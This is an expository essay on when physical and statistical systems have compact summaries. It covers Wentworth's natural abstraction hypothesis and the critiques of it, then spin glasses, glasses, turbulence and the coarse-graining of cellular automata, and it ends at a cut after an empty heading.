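The argument from smoothness doesn't explain why so many measured quantities vary smoothly in the first place. Concentrations in a cell and the density of a gas do so largely because they average over many molecules, as in Hüttemann and colleagues' account of stable macrovariables. Sloppiness then adds little to the explanation of why those quantities exist, though it does explain why their behaviour reveals so little about the parts. The examples are also a selected group, since they are models that scientists had already found worth building.

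Human height shows that a successful model with many parameters need not be sloppy. If the 12,111 variants in Yengo and colleagues' score were all inherited independently, the Fisher information about each variant's weight would be proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of gene copies that carry the variant. For values of p between 1% and 50%, this varies by a factor of only about 25. The comparison doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, because the weights all have the same units. No small set of combinations dominates, and predicting the heights of individuals requires thousands of weights. Predicting only the distribution of heights in the population is much easier. The genetic scores follow a bell curve, so the weights matter almost entirely through two combinations, which determine the mean and variance of the scores.

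## Does physics support the natural abstraction hypothesis?

Causal states always exist, but they are not guaranteed to be short. In 2021 John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who defined abstraction as information at a distance, conjectured that short summaries are nevertheless common in our universe. In his natural abstraction hypothesis, he proposed first that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Second, he proposed that these summaries are the concepts people use, such as trees, cars and temperature. Third, he proposed that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, would learn roughly the same summaries.

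A gear contains about 10^24 vibrating atoms, but almost all of its effect on the rest of the gearbox depends on its angle of rotation. Different minds might track different properties of the gear, such as its speed or temperature, but if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, they choose from the same discrete set. Hardly any mind would track the square of the speed times the cube root of the temperature, although infinitely many such combinations exist.

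Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and those goals concern things like trees and other people, not the positions of atoms. If AI systems form the same concepts as people, researchers could look for those concepts inside a system and state goals in terms of them. In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a review of the evidence, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85% that the things people value are natural abstractions, but he was less sure about human values themselves.

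One of his arguments is based on how people learn words. A one-megabyte image has eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. An arbitrary rule for which of them show a dog would need a separate label for each one. Yet people usually understand what "dog" means after someone points out one to five dogs. They must already have narrowed the possible meanings to a few candidates, and different people must have arrived at similar candidates from different experiences. This is good evidence that people share a list of concepts, but weaker evidence about other kinds of mind, because people also have similar brains.

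### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's mathematical work mainly concerns the first part of the hypothesis. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is named after the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Let M₀ be the original message, M₁ the version the next player hears, and so on. Each version depends only on the one before it.

Suppose the message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each player flips it with probability 0.1. Each step then multiplies the correlation with the original by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

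| Steps | Correlation with the original | Information about the original, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A second bit that every player copies correctly stays intact however many steps the chain has. Wentworth's informal version of the theorem is that, over a long enough chain, all information is either completely lost, like the first bit, or perfectly preserved, like the second.

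The proof starts from the fact that processing a later version of the message can't add information about the original. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ therefore never rises as n increases. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and each step late in the chain loses almost no information about M₀.

The other half of the proof shows what it means for a step to lose nothing at all. In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang considers messages with finitely many possible values. He shows that M₁ and M₂ contain equal amounts of information about M₀ exactly when

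P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂)

for every pair of values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. In other words, someone who hears M₁ and someone who hears M₂ always draw the same conclusions about the original. Some function of M₁ must therefore equal some function of M₂ with certainty. Wentworth calls such a relation a deterministic constraint. In the two-bit example, the constraint is that the second bit of one message equals the second bit of the next.

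To apply this to physics, Wentworth replaces the players with nested layers. Each layer is a Markov blanket, which means that, given the state of that boundary, everything inside it is independent of everything outside. For someone measuring a toaster's temperature from across the room, the layers are successive shells of air around the toaster. The layers can also be successive moments in time. For a gas in a sealed, insulated box, each layer is the microstate at one moment, and the surviving information is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which never change.

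### Noisy copies and redundant information

Information can survive indefinitely even if nobody copies it exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, with a typical error of one millimetre each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. After 20 rounds there are about a million pieces, and a typical piece differs from the original by 4.5 millimetres. But the average length of all the pieces differs from the original by only about one millimetre, and this remains true however many rounds follow.

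Each round has twice as many pieces as the last, so the errors in the average length shrink. The average changes by about 1/√(2ⁿ) millimetres in round n, so it comes closer to being preserved with each round but is never preserved exactly. The theorem's constraints have to be exact only in the limit, so the contrast between perfect preservation and complete loss is misleading for any particular step.

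In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth generalised the idea beyond a particular sequence of layers. He starts with a large set of variables, discards the value of one, and draws a new value from the probabilities implied by all the others. He repeats this many times with different variables. Information survives this resampling only if other variables also contain it. For example, a coin and an always accurate written record of how it landed can each be restored from the other. If the record has a 10% chance of being wrong, information about how the coin landed is gradually lost, like the bit in the game of telephone.

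Having many copies slows this decay. Suppose n people each measure the length of a stick with a typical error σ. Resampling the length and then all the measurements moves their average by about σ√(2/n). With a million measurements, the average drifts by about 0.14σ in 10,000 rounds and 14σ in 100 million. For any finite number of variables, how redundant information is therefore depends on how many rounds of resampling it survives.

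In the gear, every small patch of metal moves with the overall rotation, so resampling one patch leaves the rotation speed unchanged. Wentworth argues that, given the information that survives resampling, distant patches are independent and only neighbouring ones affect each other directly. He describes his proofs as having "physics-level rigor", with unresolved questions about how to take the infinite limits.

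### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell later simplified the theory by directly stating two conditions that a good summary must meet. The parts of the system must be independent once the summary is known (mediation), and any one part must be enough to work out the summary (redundancy). They call a summary that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Suppose Alice draws a picture with green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of the green ones, and Bob adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures because they contain everything the pictures share and each picture contains all of them.

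Some systems have no natural latent. One example is three flips of a coin whose unknown probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The coin's bias satisfies mediation, but a single flip gives little information about it, so redundancy fails. No other variable works either. Any variable that can be worked out from the first flip alone is either a constant or equivalent to that flip's result. A constant fails mediation because the flips are dependent, since after one head the next flip has a two-thirds chance of being heads. The first flip's result fails redundancy because the second flip matches it only two thirds of the time.

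If we split 1,000 flips into two halves of 500, we can estimate the bias from either half with a typical error of about 0.02 or less. The halves are also independent once the bias is known, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. Three flips differ from 1,000 only in degree, since the same summary is much less accurate with three.

For an isolated gas, the parts can be the microstates at widely separated times. The average energy per molecule is the same each time, and chaos makes the remaining details practically independent. The parts can also be separate regions at one time. A cubic micrometre of ordinary air contains about 27 million molecules, enough to estimate the average energy per molecule to within about 0.02%.

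The natural latent can depend on how the system is divided. If two gases push against opposite sides of a movable piston, they settle at the same pressure but may have different temperatures. Pressure is then the natural latent of the two gases, whereas regions within either gas share both a pressure and a temperature.

In a cold Ising magnet, the natural latent is the majority direction, and one spin is not quite enough to identify it. In the mean-field magnet at half its critical temperature, a single spin points against the majority 2% of the time, but a majority vote among nine widely separated spins gives the wrong direction less than once in a million.

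### How much information survives?

These results describe the information that survives but don't limit how much there is. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called the first part of the hypothesis "basically proven", but acknowledged that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected in a 2023 critique. Its appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, points out that the Telephone Theorem also holds for a chain that preserves everything. If each player copies a page of 10,000 random bits without error, the surviving summary is 10,000 bits long.

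One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* commented that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological", although the proof was not trivial. The theorem's summary is just the list of probabilities that someone who has heard the current message would assign to each possible original message. This list can be as complicated as the current message.

Physical systems can also preserve a great deal of information. When two of a million identical balls on a frictionless circular track collide elastically, they exchange velocities, so the list of velocities never changes, only which ball has which. Small uncertainties in the velocities eventually make the positions unpredictable, but all million values in the list are conserved. In a box, balls usually collide at an angle, which redistributes their velocities, and little more than the total energy is conserved. Both systems obey local laws and have deterministic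 constraints, but they differ in the number of constraints, which the theorem doesn't determine.

Wentworth accepted this criticism. He replied that he had relied on intuitions from physics in assuming that deterministic constraints imply a low dimension in practice, and that the assumption is arguably untrue in general. Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they thought the evidence for this came from examples and intuition, not from the theorems.

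The physical argument for short summaries relies on locality, noise and chaos. Influences have to pass through everything in between, and most microscopic details are lost along the way. This explains the loss, but physicists still have to examine the particular system to find out how much information remains, as they do with the conservation laws of a fluid.

Some of the summaries in Wentworth's examples are very large. He treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent of large random groups of dogs. These properties include the typical dog genome, which he puts at about 1.2 gigabytes. That is tiny compared with a full description of every atom in every dog, so it fits the wording of the hypothesis, but it is far larger than the handful of variables that describe a gas. Natural selection and accurate copying preserve the genome over many generations without making it short.

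### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Another line of Wentworth's work starts from a classical theorem about sufficient statistics, which Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois proved in the 1930s. Suppose that someone draws many independent samples from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ, and that the set of possible values does not depend on θ. If a fixed number of quantities summarises everything the samples reveal about θ, however many samples there are, then under mild conditions the distribution has the form

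P(x|θ) = h(x) × e^(u₁(θ)g₁(x) + … + u_D(θ)g_D(x)) / Z(θ).

Statisticians call this an exponential family. The summary consists of D totals, each the sum of one function g over all the samples. Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Bell curves form one such family, with g₁ = x and g₂ = x², so the sum of the samples and the sum of their squares are enough to estimate the mean and variance.

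The lamp that shines on a long wall casts spots of light that follow a Cauchy distribution, which is not an exponential family. Keeping all the information that 1,000 spots give about the lamp's position along the wall requires keeping all 1,000 spot positions.

Wentworth's generalised version allows the variables to depend on each other, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. It assumes that D numbers summarise all the information the system contains about its parameters, where D is much smaller than the number of variables. It follows that the system has the exponential form, apart from a small number of exceptional variables. Because the theorem assumes a short summary, it can't be used to show that one exists.

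Wentworth hoped to combine this result with the Telephone Theorem. If the information that survives at a distance always had exponential form, a computer could represent an abstraction with a few functions and their weights instead of a complete probability distribution. In 2022 he announced a proof of a key step, but the proof was wrong. He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought there was an 80% chance the statement itself was false.

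Even when the theorem applies, a short summary of the parameters doesn't imply a short summary of the state. The Ising model, for example, is an exponential family. If the model's form is known, the total magnetisation and the number of agreeing neighbour pairs contain all the information in a configuration about the temperature and the field. This is true even at the critical point, where predicting distant spins requires many more than two variables.

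### Does the choice of variables matter?

All of these definitions require someone to divide the system into parts first. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the difficulty with two particles that are always on the same side of a line's midpoint. The two positions share information, because knowing one narrows down the other. But a physicist might describe the pair by its centre of mass and separation, and these two quantities may share no information.

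For example, suppose the two positions follow bell curves with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. They share about 1.2 bits of information. The centre of mass and the separation are independent, so they share zero bits, even though either pair of numbers determines the other. Listing every variable twice has the opposite effect, making all the information redundant.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe provides a strongly preferred way to divide it. Nothing in nature would lead an observer to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space. An observer can still describe each patch in different ways, but the choice of description doesn't affect what the patches share.

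One critic answered that physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. Each displacement depends on every particle in the group. The critic also pointed out that many small local changes of variables can add up to a change that mixes distant parts.

If two particles are far apart, locality is enough to choose their positions over their centre of mass as variables, because only the positions are local quantities. It gives less guidance for systems without an obvious geometry, such as an economy or a network of acquaintances.

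### What happens at finite distances?

The Telephone Theorem concerns infinitely long chains, but people use abstractions over limited distances. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's gear example, the speed of rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. In the limit of infinite distance or time, the gear's speed is as irrelevant as the vibration of one of its atoms.

For example, suppose that each player passes on a three-bit message, flipping the first bit with probability 0.1, the second with probability 0.0001, and the third never. Between steps 30 and 100, the message contains between 1.9 and 2 bits of information about the original, because almost all the information in the first bit has been lost and almost none in the second. After 100,000 steps, only the information in the third bit remains. The theorem identifies the third bit, but anyone who receives the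 message after 50 steps needs the second one too.

The appendix to the critique suggests looking for such plateaus, where the amount of information hardly changes over many steps. It also describes an unpublished result by Wentworth for finite systems. Suppose 1,000 variables together contain at most 10 bits about some target. If someone removes them one at a time, the losses can't add up to more than 10 bits, so at least one removal loses no more than 0.01 bits. At that point, the remaining information is nearly redundant. But this alone doesn't guarantee a plateau, since the information could decline evenly, by 0.01 bits at every removal.

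Wentworth agreed that finite approximations are the right approach and said they had become a major focus of his work. Natural latents are an improvement in this respect because both of their conditions can hold approximately. But one still has to check whether each system has plateaus separated by wide gaps, as in the three-bit message, or a continuous decline.

### When no single part reveals the whole

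Redundancy is also a problem for everyday objects. A reader of Wentworth's work on natural latents observed that no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. The information is in the arrangement of many atoms. Information theorists call information synergistic if several parts reveal it together but not separately. For example, knowing the result of one of two fair coin tosses doesn't help predict whether they match, but knowing both results determines the answer.

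Looking at a larger part often solves the problem. For example, a fragment of DNA identifies the species. The reader's harder example is a precisely engineered microscopic machine. One of its arms might be in the same position whether the machine is gathering material or travelling, so it may be impossible to tell what the machine is doing even from a fairly large component.

Wentworth called this an active topic of research. Requiring that the dog be recognisable from every single atom is too strict, but requiring only that it remain recognisable when any one atom is missing is too weak, since people can recognise it with far more missing. He considered an intermediate condition, that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog. But he noted that someone could encode a message so that it can be recovered from any 2% of the parts, while smaller samples contain no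 information about it. In that case the parts might not become nearly independent in the way the theory needs.

He suggested that such codes require parts with an enormous number of possible states, so limiting that number might exclude them. The limit would probably have to be strict. Adi Shamir's 1979 cryptographic scheme can divide a secret among a million parts of only about 20 bits each, so that any 20,000 parts reveal the secret but any 19,999 reveal nothing. Natural objects probably don't store information this way very often, but a proof that relies on this must state it as an assumption.

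Building abstractions in levels may also help. Atoms form molecules, molecules form tissues, and tissues form animals. Someone may be able to recognize a dog from a patch of fur or a bone, but not from its atoms. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works in general, and it requires a theory of how to find the right intermediate levels.

### Does the observer choose the summary?

*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions, and acknowledges that it overlaps heavily with an earlier post, "Natural abstractions are observer-dependent". Thermodynamics provides a strong version of this objection. To derive thermodynamics from mechanics, physicists group microstates that they regard as equivalent, and they usually assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The laws of mechanics alone supply neither the grouping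 nor the assumption. If even thermodynamics, the standard example of a natural summary, requires such choices, other observers might choose differently.

A reply in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 project update, is that accurate predictions remain true however anyone represents them. Energy is conserved in parts of the universe that no human will ever see, and any mind that developed there would have to cope with that fact. This is a good answer to the suggestion that energy is merely a human convention, but it doesn't show that every mind would need to predict what energy helps to predict.

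Observers with different instruments can form compatible summaries of the same system. Suppose a sealed tank contains a mixture of two argon isotopes. An engineer who measures only pressure can treat the mixture as a single gas, while a chemist with a mass spectrometer also needs the proportion of each isotope. That proportion is a natural latent too, because it can be measured in any region of the well-mixed gas and stays the same over time. The chemist adds it to the engineer's summary, which remains correct.

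Observers at very different scales might share no abstractions. A mind that existed for a nanosecond and could sense only a few molecules would have no use for pressure. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for minds that make similar predictions over similar distances and times. Agreement between people and existing AI systems is weak evidence that minds less like ours would also agree, because these systems learn largely from text and photographs that people produced.

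### Translating between two minds

In a 2025 paper on latent variables that are stable across ontologies, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one mind can translate another's concepts. An ontology here is the set of internal variables a mind uses to explain its observations. They considered two minds that make the same predictions about the same observations but may explain them with different variables.

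In the central argument, X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the observations. The first mind has a variable A that satisfies mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once A is known. The second has a variable B that satisfies redundancy, meaning that B can be calculated from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. If B were still uncertain once A was known, X₁ and X₂ would not be independent, because each would determine the value of B. So A must determine B. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and the two minds have the same concept in different forms.

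This argument is the best theoretical support for convergence so far, because it assumes nothing about how either mind works internally. But the minds must already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into parts. The argument also applies only when suitable variables exist, and it doesn't show how often they exist or how large they are.

Even a familiar concept like "tree" can lack a natural latent. Two firs share more with each other than either does with an acacia, so they remain dependent given a variable that contains only what all trees share. If the variable also includes what firs share, it can't be recovered from an acacia. One remedy is to treat each species as a natural latent of its members and "tree" as a natural latent of the species.

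Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation" (2025) provides a more general framework for information that only some parts share. It divides the information among several variables, each attached to the parts it helps to describe. In a good arrangement, describing a few parts requires only the variables attached to them, and these contain little irrelevant information. For the two pictures, the variables are the green lines, Alice's purple lines and Bob's purple lines. For trees, there can be one variable for all trees, another for firs and another for acacias. Eisenstat proves that sufficiently efficient arrangements of the same data must approximately agree on which parts share which information.

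Even an exact correspondence between two minds' concepts may be useless in practice, because mutual information does not measure how long it takes to compute one concept from the other. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to calculate but that they believe are extremely hard to reverse. If one mind stores a number and another stores only the output of such a function, both have the same information, yet the second may be unable to recover the number within the lifetime of the universe. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection in 2023, and Wentworth agreed that his results did not address how minds represent their abstractions. To guarantee that one mind can understand another, a theory would have to limit the computation needed to translate between their concepts, as well as the information lost in translation.

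## Which systems resist a compact summary?

Gases, magnets and gears have short summaries because their microscopic details average out, die away quickly or follow a few slow variables. Each mechanism works only under certain conditions. Spin glasses, ordinary glasses, turbulent fluids and some computations violate at least one of these conditions, but researchers can still summarise part of their behaviour.

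### Spin glasses

Suppose three spins interact, and each pair has less energy when its spins are opposite. If the first spin is up and the second is down, the third has to match one of them. Six of the eight states have two opposite pairs and tie for the lowest energy. The other two, all up and all down, have none. If each pair had less energy when its spins matched, only those two states would tie for the lowest energy. Knowing the system is in a lowest-energy state would then leave one bit of uncertainty about which state it is in, compared with about 2.6 bits in the first case.

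Physicists call this conflict frustration. It is widespread in spin glasses, such as copper with manganese atoms scattered through it at random. Whether the spins of two manganese atoms tend to point the same way or opposite ways depends on the distance between the atoms, which can't move once the metal is solid.

A system with random couplings can still have a short summary. Suppose we choose a random pattern of ups and downs, then choose couplings that favour matching spins where the pattern's values are equal and opposite spins where they differ. The couplings would look random, but the only two lowest-energy states would be the pattern and its reverse, so the spins' similarity to the pattern would work as an order parameter, like the staggered magnetisation of an antiferromagnet. This fails when the sign of each coupling is independent of the others, because half of all triangles are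 then frustrated and no pattern satisfies every pair.

In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed an order parameter that doesn't require knowing the pattern. It is

q = (1/N) × (sum over all spins of the square of each spin's average over time).

Suppose half the spins in a cold spin glass are frozen with an average of +0.8 and half with −0.8. The magnetisation is zero, as in a hot magnet, where every spin averages zero. But q, the mean of the squared spin averages, is 0.64 in the spin glass and zero in the hot magnet.

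Another way to express the same idea is to compare two copies of one sample that have identical couplings but settle independently. Their overlap is the fraction of spins that match minus the fraction that don't. In the mean-field magnet at half its critical temperature, the overlap is +0.92 if the copies are magnetized in the same direction and −0.92 if they are magnetized in opposite directions. According to *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models* (2024), physicists at first expected spin glasses to behave the same way, with only two possible overlaps in a very large sample.

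David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick tested this expectation on a model in which every spin interacts with every other through a random coupling. Their calculation gave a negative entropy at absolute zero, which is impossible for a system with discrete states. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi found a solution without this defect. He divided imaginary copies of the system into blocks, divided those into smaller blocks, and let the number of levels grow without limit. His solution needs a function x(q) as its order parameter rather than a single overlap. *The full replica symmetry breaking solution in mean-field spin glass models* (2019) describes x(q) as the probability that two equilibrium states have an overlap of at most q.

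The function has to cover a range of overlaps because a cold sample has many possible frozen states that no symmetry connects. These states are arranged like a family tree. If states A and B have an overlap of 0.7, and B and C have an overlap of 0.4, then A and C must have an overlap of 0.4. Parisi's solution gives a lowest energy per spin of about −0.763 in the usual units, compared with −0.798 from the earlier calculation. *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2026) discusses Talagrand's proof that Parisi's formula for the free energy is correct.

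Nearly every large sample has the same free energy per spin, so it only has to be calculated once. But *Spin Glasses*, a review of the subject, points out that only a handful of states have an appreciable probability in any one sample, and that the distribution of overlaps between states differs from sample to sample, however large the samples are. Parisi's function describes the average over samples and doesn't specify which way any spin points. Specifying this for a sample of 1,000 spins takes 1,000 numbers, and calculating them requires 499,500 couplings, which someone would have to list one by one, like the weights in a genetic score for height.

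Physicists still disagree about whether Parisi's solution applies to real, three-dimensional spin glasses, where distant atoms hardly interact. *Nature of the Spin Glass Phase in Finite Dimensional (Ising) Spin Glasses* (2020) lists what it would imply, including infinitely many states unrelated by symmetry and a spin-glass phase that survives in a weak magnetic field. The main rival, the droplet picture, has only two states, which differ by flipping every spin. If the droplet picture is right, Edwards and Anderson's single number is a sufficient order parameter, but the frozen pattern would still differ in every sample, and describing it would take one value for each spin.

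### Structural glasses

Window glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise. The liquid's viscosity can rise by a factor of more than ten billion while the arrangement of its molecules looks almost unchanged. Sethna's procedure for choosing an order parameter starts with the symmetry that the transition breaks. A glass has no obvious broken symmetry, and physicists have not agreed on an order parameter for it.

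In *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids* (2015), Schoenholz, Cubuk and Liu used machine learning to look for a structural variable instead. Particles in a cold liquid mostly rattle in place, but now and then a small group rearranges. *Combining Machine Learning and Physics to Understand Glassy Systems* (2017) describes the method. The researchers collect examples of places where a rearrangement is about to happen and places that are unusually stable. They describe each particle's surroundings with a list of numbers, such as how many neighbours it has at each distance. An algorithm then finds the weighted sum of these numbers that best separates the two groups. The result is the particle's softness, which is positive on the side of the boundary where rearrangements are likely.

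In the simulations, 90% of the particles that rearranged were soft, meaning they had positive softness, but a soft particle can still be unlikely to rearrange at any given moment. Suppose that 30% of all particles are soft and that one particle in 1,000 rearranges in the next moment. A soft particle then has a 0.3% chance of rearranging, about 21 times the chance for a particle that isn't soft. Softness predicts where rearrangements are likely, and most of the remaining uncertainty about which particles will rearrange is due to chance.

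Schoenholz and colleagues also found that softness starts to correlate with motion at the temperature where the liquid first shows the sluggishness typical of glasses. A simple model based on softness reproduced the slow relaxation in their simulations very well. This is good evidence that the structure of a glass affects its dynamics, which earlier studies had struggled to show.

However, softness is a much weaker summary than magnetisation. It replaces a long description of each particle's surroundings with one number, but a glass with a million particles still has a million values of softness. These values change whenever neighbouring particles rearrange, so forecasting also needs a rule for how softness evolves. Schoenholz and colleagues write that a theory of this evolution would amount to a theory of glassy dynamics. For now, softness is most useful for predicting averages, such as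 how quickly a liquid relaxes at a given temperature.

### Turbulence

A turbulent fluid obeys the Navier–Stokes equation, so the velocity at every point is a closed description. Describing the flow with fewer variables, such as average velocities, is harder because the equation contains products of velocities, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. If the velocity at some point is 1 half of the time and 3 the other half, its average is 2 and the square of the average is 4, but the average of the square is 5. The equation for the average velocity contains the average of the square, which can't be calculated from the average velocity alone. The equation for the average of the square contains averages of three velocities multiplied together, the equation for those contains averages of four, and so on without end. Engineers therefore cut the series off with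 an approximation and fit the missing constants to experiments.

Slaving doesn't solve this problem in turbulence, because the discarded motions aren't much faster than the retained ones. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until viscosity turns the energy of the smallest into heat. In Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, an eddy's lifetime is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as wide lasts 63% as long. In the earlier two-variable example, by contrast, the fast variable decayed a hundred times faster than the slow one grew. Wherever we draw the line between large and small eddies, the largest discarded eddies last almost as long as the smallest retained ones, and the effects of the discarded eddies reappear as memory in the reduced equation.

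The number of variables is also enormous. The Reynolds number, Re, is the flow's speed times its width divided by the fluid's viscosity. The smallest eddies are narrower than the largest by a factor of about Re^(3/4). When Re is a million, this factor is about 30,000, and a three-dimensional grid fine enough to show every eddy needs about 3 × 10^13 points.

The statistics of the eddies are simple. Kolmogorov's theory implies that the energy at each wavelength follows a power law with an exponent of 5/3, and measurements in wind tunnels, tidal channels and the atmosphere agree closely. Violent fluctuations are rare but more common than the theory predicts, so the theory is less accurate for statistics that depend on extremes.

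The power law also determines how many modes a partial description needs. Eddies larger than about 1/32 of the largest size hold 90% of the energy, and describing them takes roughly 32,000 modes. Capturing 99% requires including eddies down to 1/1,000 of the largest size, which takes about a billion modes. These mode counts stay the same if the Reynolds number increases further. Engineers take advantage of this by simulating the large eddies and approximating the average effect of the small ones.

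### The onset of turbulence

Turbulence has a better summary near the lowest flow speed at which it can persist. In a slow enough flow, any disturbance dies out and the fluid moves in smooth layers, called laminar flow. At slightly higher speeds, turbulent patches appear among laminar regions. A patch can die out or spread to the fluid next to it, but a laminar region becomes turbulent only if a neighbouring region is already turbulent.

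The physicist Yves Pomeau suggested that this process belongs to the same universality class as directed percolation, a model that also describes simple epidemics. In directed percolation, each active site can activate its neighbours at the next step with some probability. Activity always dies out below a critical probability, but can last forever above it. For turbulence, the order parameter is the turbulent fraction, the share of the flow that is turbulent.

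The first tests contradicted Pomeau's idea that the transition to turbulence behaves like directed percolation, which has a continuous transition. *The phase transition to turbulence in spatially extended shear flows* (2021) recounts that early experiments and simulations found a sudden jump in the turbulent fraction. They used Couette flow, in which a fluid fills the gap between two surfaces and at least one of the surfaces moves. *The universality class of the transition to turbulence* (2015) reports later experiments and simulations that followed Couette flow for long periods close to the critical point. The laminar gaps between turbulent patches had no typical length, and their lengths followed power laws. The study compares the measured exponents with those of directed percolation.

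Turbulence in that flow could spread in essentially one direction. *Universal continuous transition to turbulence in a planar shear flow* (2017) simulated a flow in which it could spread in two. The gaps between turbulent regions agreed well with directed percolation in time and across the flow. Along the flow, they fitted poorly at the critical point itself, but a second method, using simulations on either side of it, gave the expected exponent. In two dimensions, the turbulent fraction grows as roughly the 0.58 power of the distance from the critical Reynolds number, so doubling the distance increases the fraction by about 50%.

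The analogy holds only near the critical point, and even there it is incomplete. *From directed percolation to patterned turbulence* (2025) studied flows only about 3% above the critical point, where the turbulent fraction still follows the 0.58 power. The turbulent regions were more orderly than directed percolation predicts, with signs of a regular pattern inside them. Fully turbulent flow, with no laminar gaps, appears only after a separate transition at a higher Reynolds number. The turbulent fraction is thus a good order parameter for the onset of turbulence, but it doesn't describe the eddies inside a turbulent patch.

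### Computations without a shortcut

Astronomers can estimate where a planet will be in a million years without calculating its position on every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that most systems offer no such shortcut. He calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes, even for someone who knows the rules and the starting state exactly. He claims that practically all behaviour that isn't obviously repetitive or nested is irreducible, and that this explains why traditional science has made so little progress with complex systems. He derives the claim about irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is an unproven hypothesis.

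His main examples are cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. One of them, Rule 110, can carry out any calculation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row. This makes some questions about its future undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every starting row.

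Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, asked whether an irreducible automaton can still have a predictable summary. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a way to replace each block with a single cell so that the new row follows its own rule. This is a strict form of closure, because running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

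Rule 128 is an easy case. A cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. If we count a pair of cells as black only when both cells are black, a pair is black after two steps exactly when it and the pairs on either side were black at the start. The pairs also obey rule 128.

A similar summary works for rule 146, even though its patterns look random. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks obey rule 128. Replacing one mixed block with another can change the detailed pattern at ever greater distances, but it never changes which blocks are completely black at the time steps when the summary applies. The summary's predictions are exact, but black regions shrink and disappear under rule 128, so the summary eventually turns white everywhere and gives no further information about the pattern.

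### What the coarse-grained automata show

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, but the summaries vary greatly in value. Their shorter first paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, explains that rule 110 never generates the sequence 01010, where 1 is black. They labelled this block 1 and every other block of five cells 0, so all the labels are 0 after one coarse step. This result is perfectly predictable but contains almost no information, which they acknowledge with the phrase "however trivial". Some later accounts left out this qualification. For example, *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 becomes a much simpler, predictable system.

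They also found summaries of rule 110 that preserve its long-term behaviour but are hardly compact. With blocks of six cells, 63 labels can replace the 64 possible blocks, and with blocks of twelve, 2,965 labels can replace 4,096.

A universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik is a better example. Each cell has 14 possible states, and the design leaves part of the rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by having cells keep their current state in the unspecified cases. Each pair of cells could then be given one of four labels that never change. The labels track three kinds of lasting structure, while the computation around those structures remains as unpredictable as before.

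This shows that a system with irreducible details can still be predictable at some scales. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, since physicists seldom want to know the exact microstate. Wolfram had partly anticipated this when he recognised that irreducible systems can have pockets of reducibility. He also writes that science will always find more details to reduce.

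His claim about exact prediction still stands. Nobody has found a general shortcut to the full state of rule 110, and some questions about it remain undecidable. The predictable labels may also not be the ones that interest anyone. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) describes rule 110 as inherently sequential, meaning that, on a widely held assumption, even a vast number of parallel processors could not speed up its simulation much. But it adds that researchers can build a complete model of the rule's larger structures, which move and collide like particles. Following a particular set of collisions may take as long as the computation they carry out.

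Irreducibility concerns the number of steps, not the number of variables. For example, suppose we repeatedly square a number and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. The state is always a single number. But if n is the product of two large secret primes, nobody who lacks the primes knows how to find the millionth value without doing about a million squarings. Someone who knows the primes can find it quickly, so a process can appear irreducible just because we are missing some information.

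### The rules that remain

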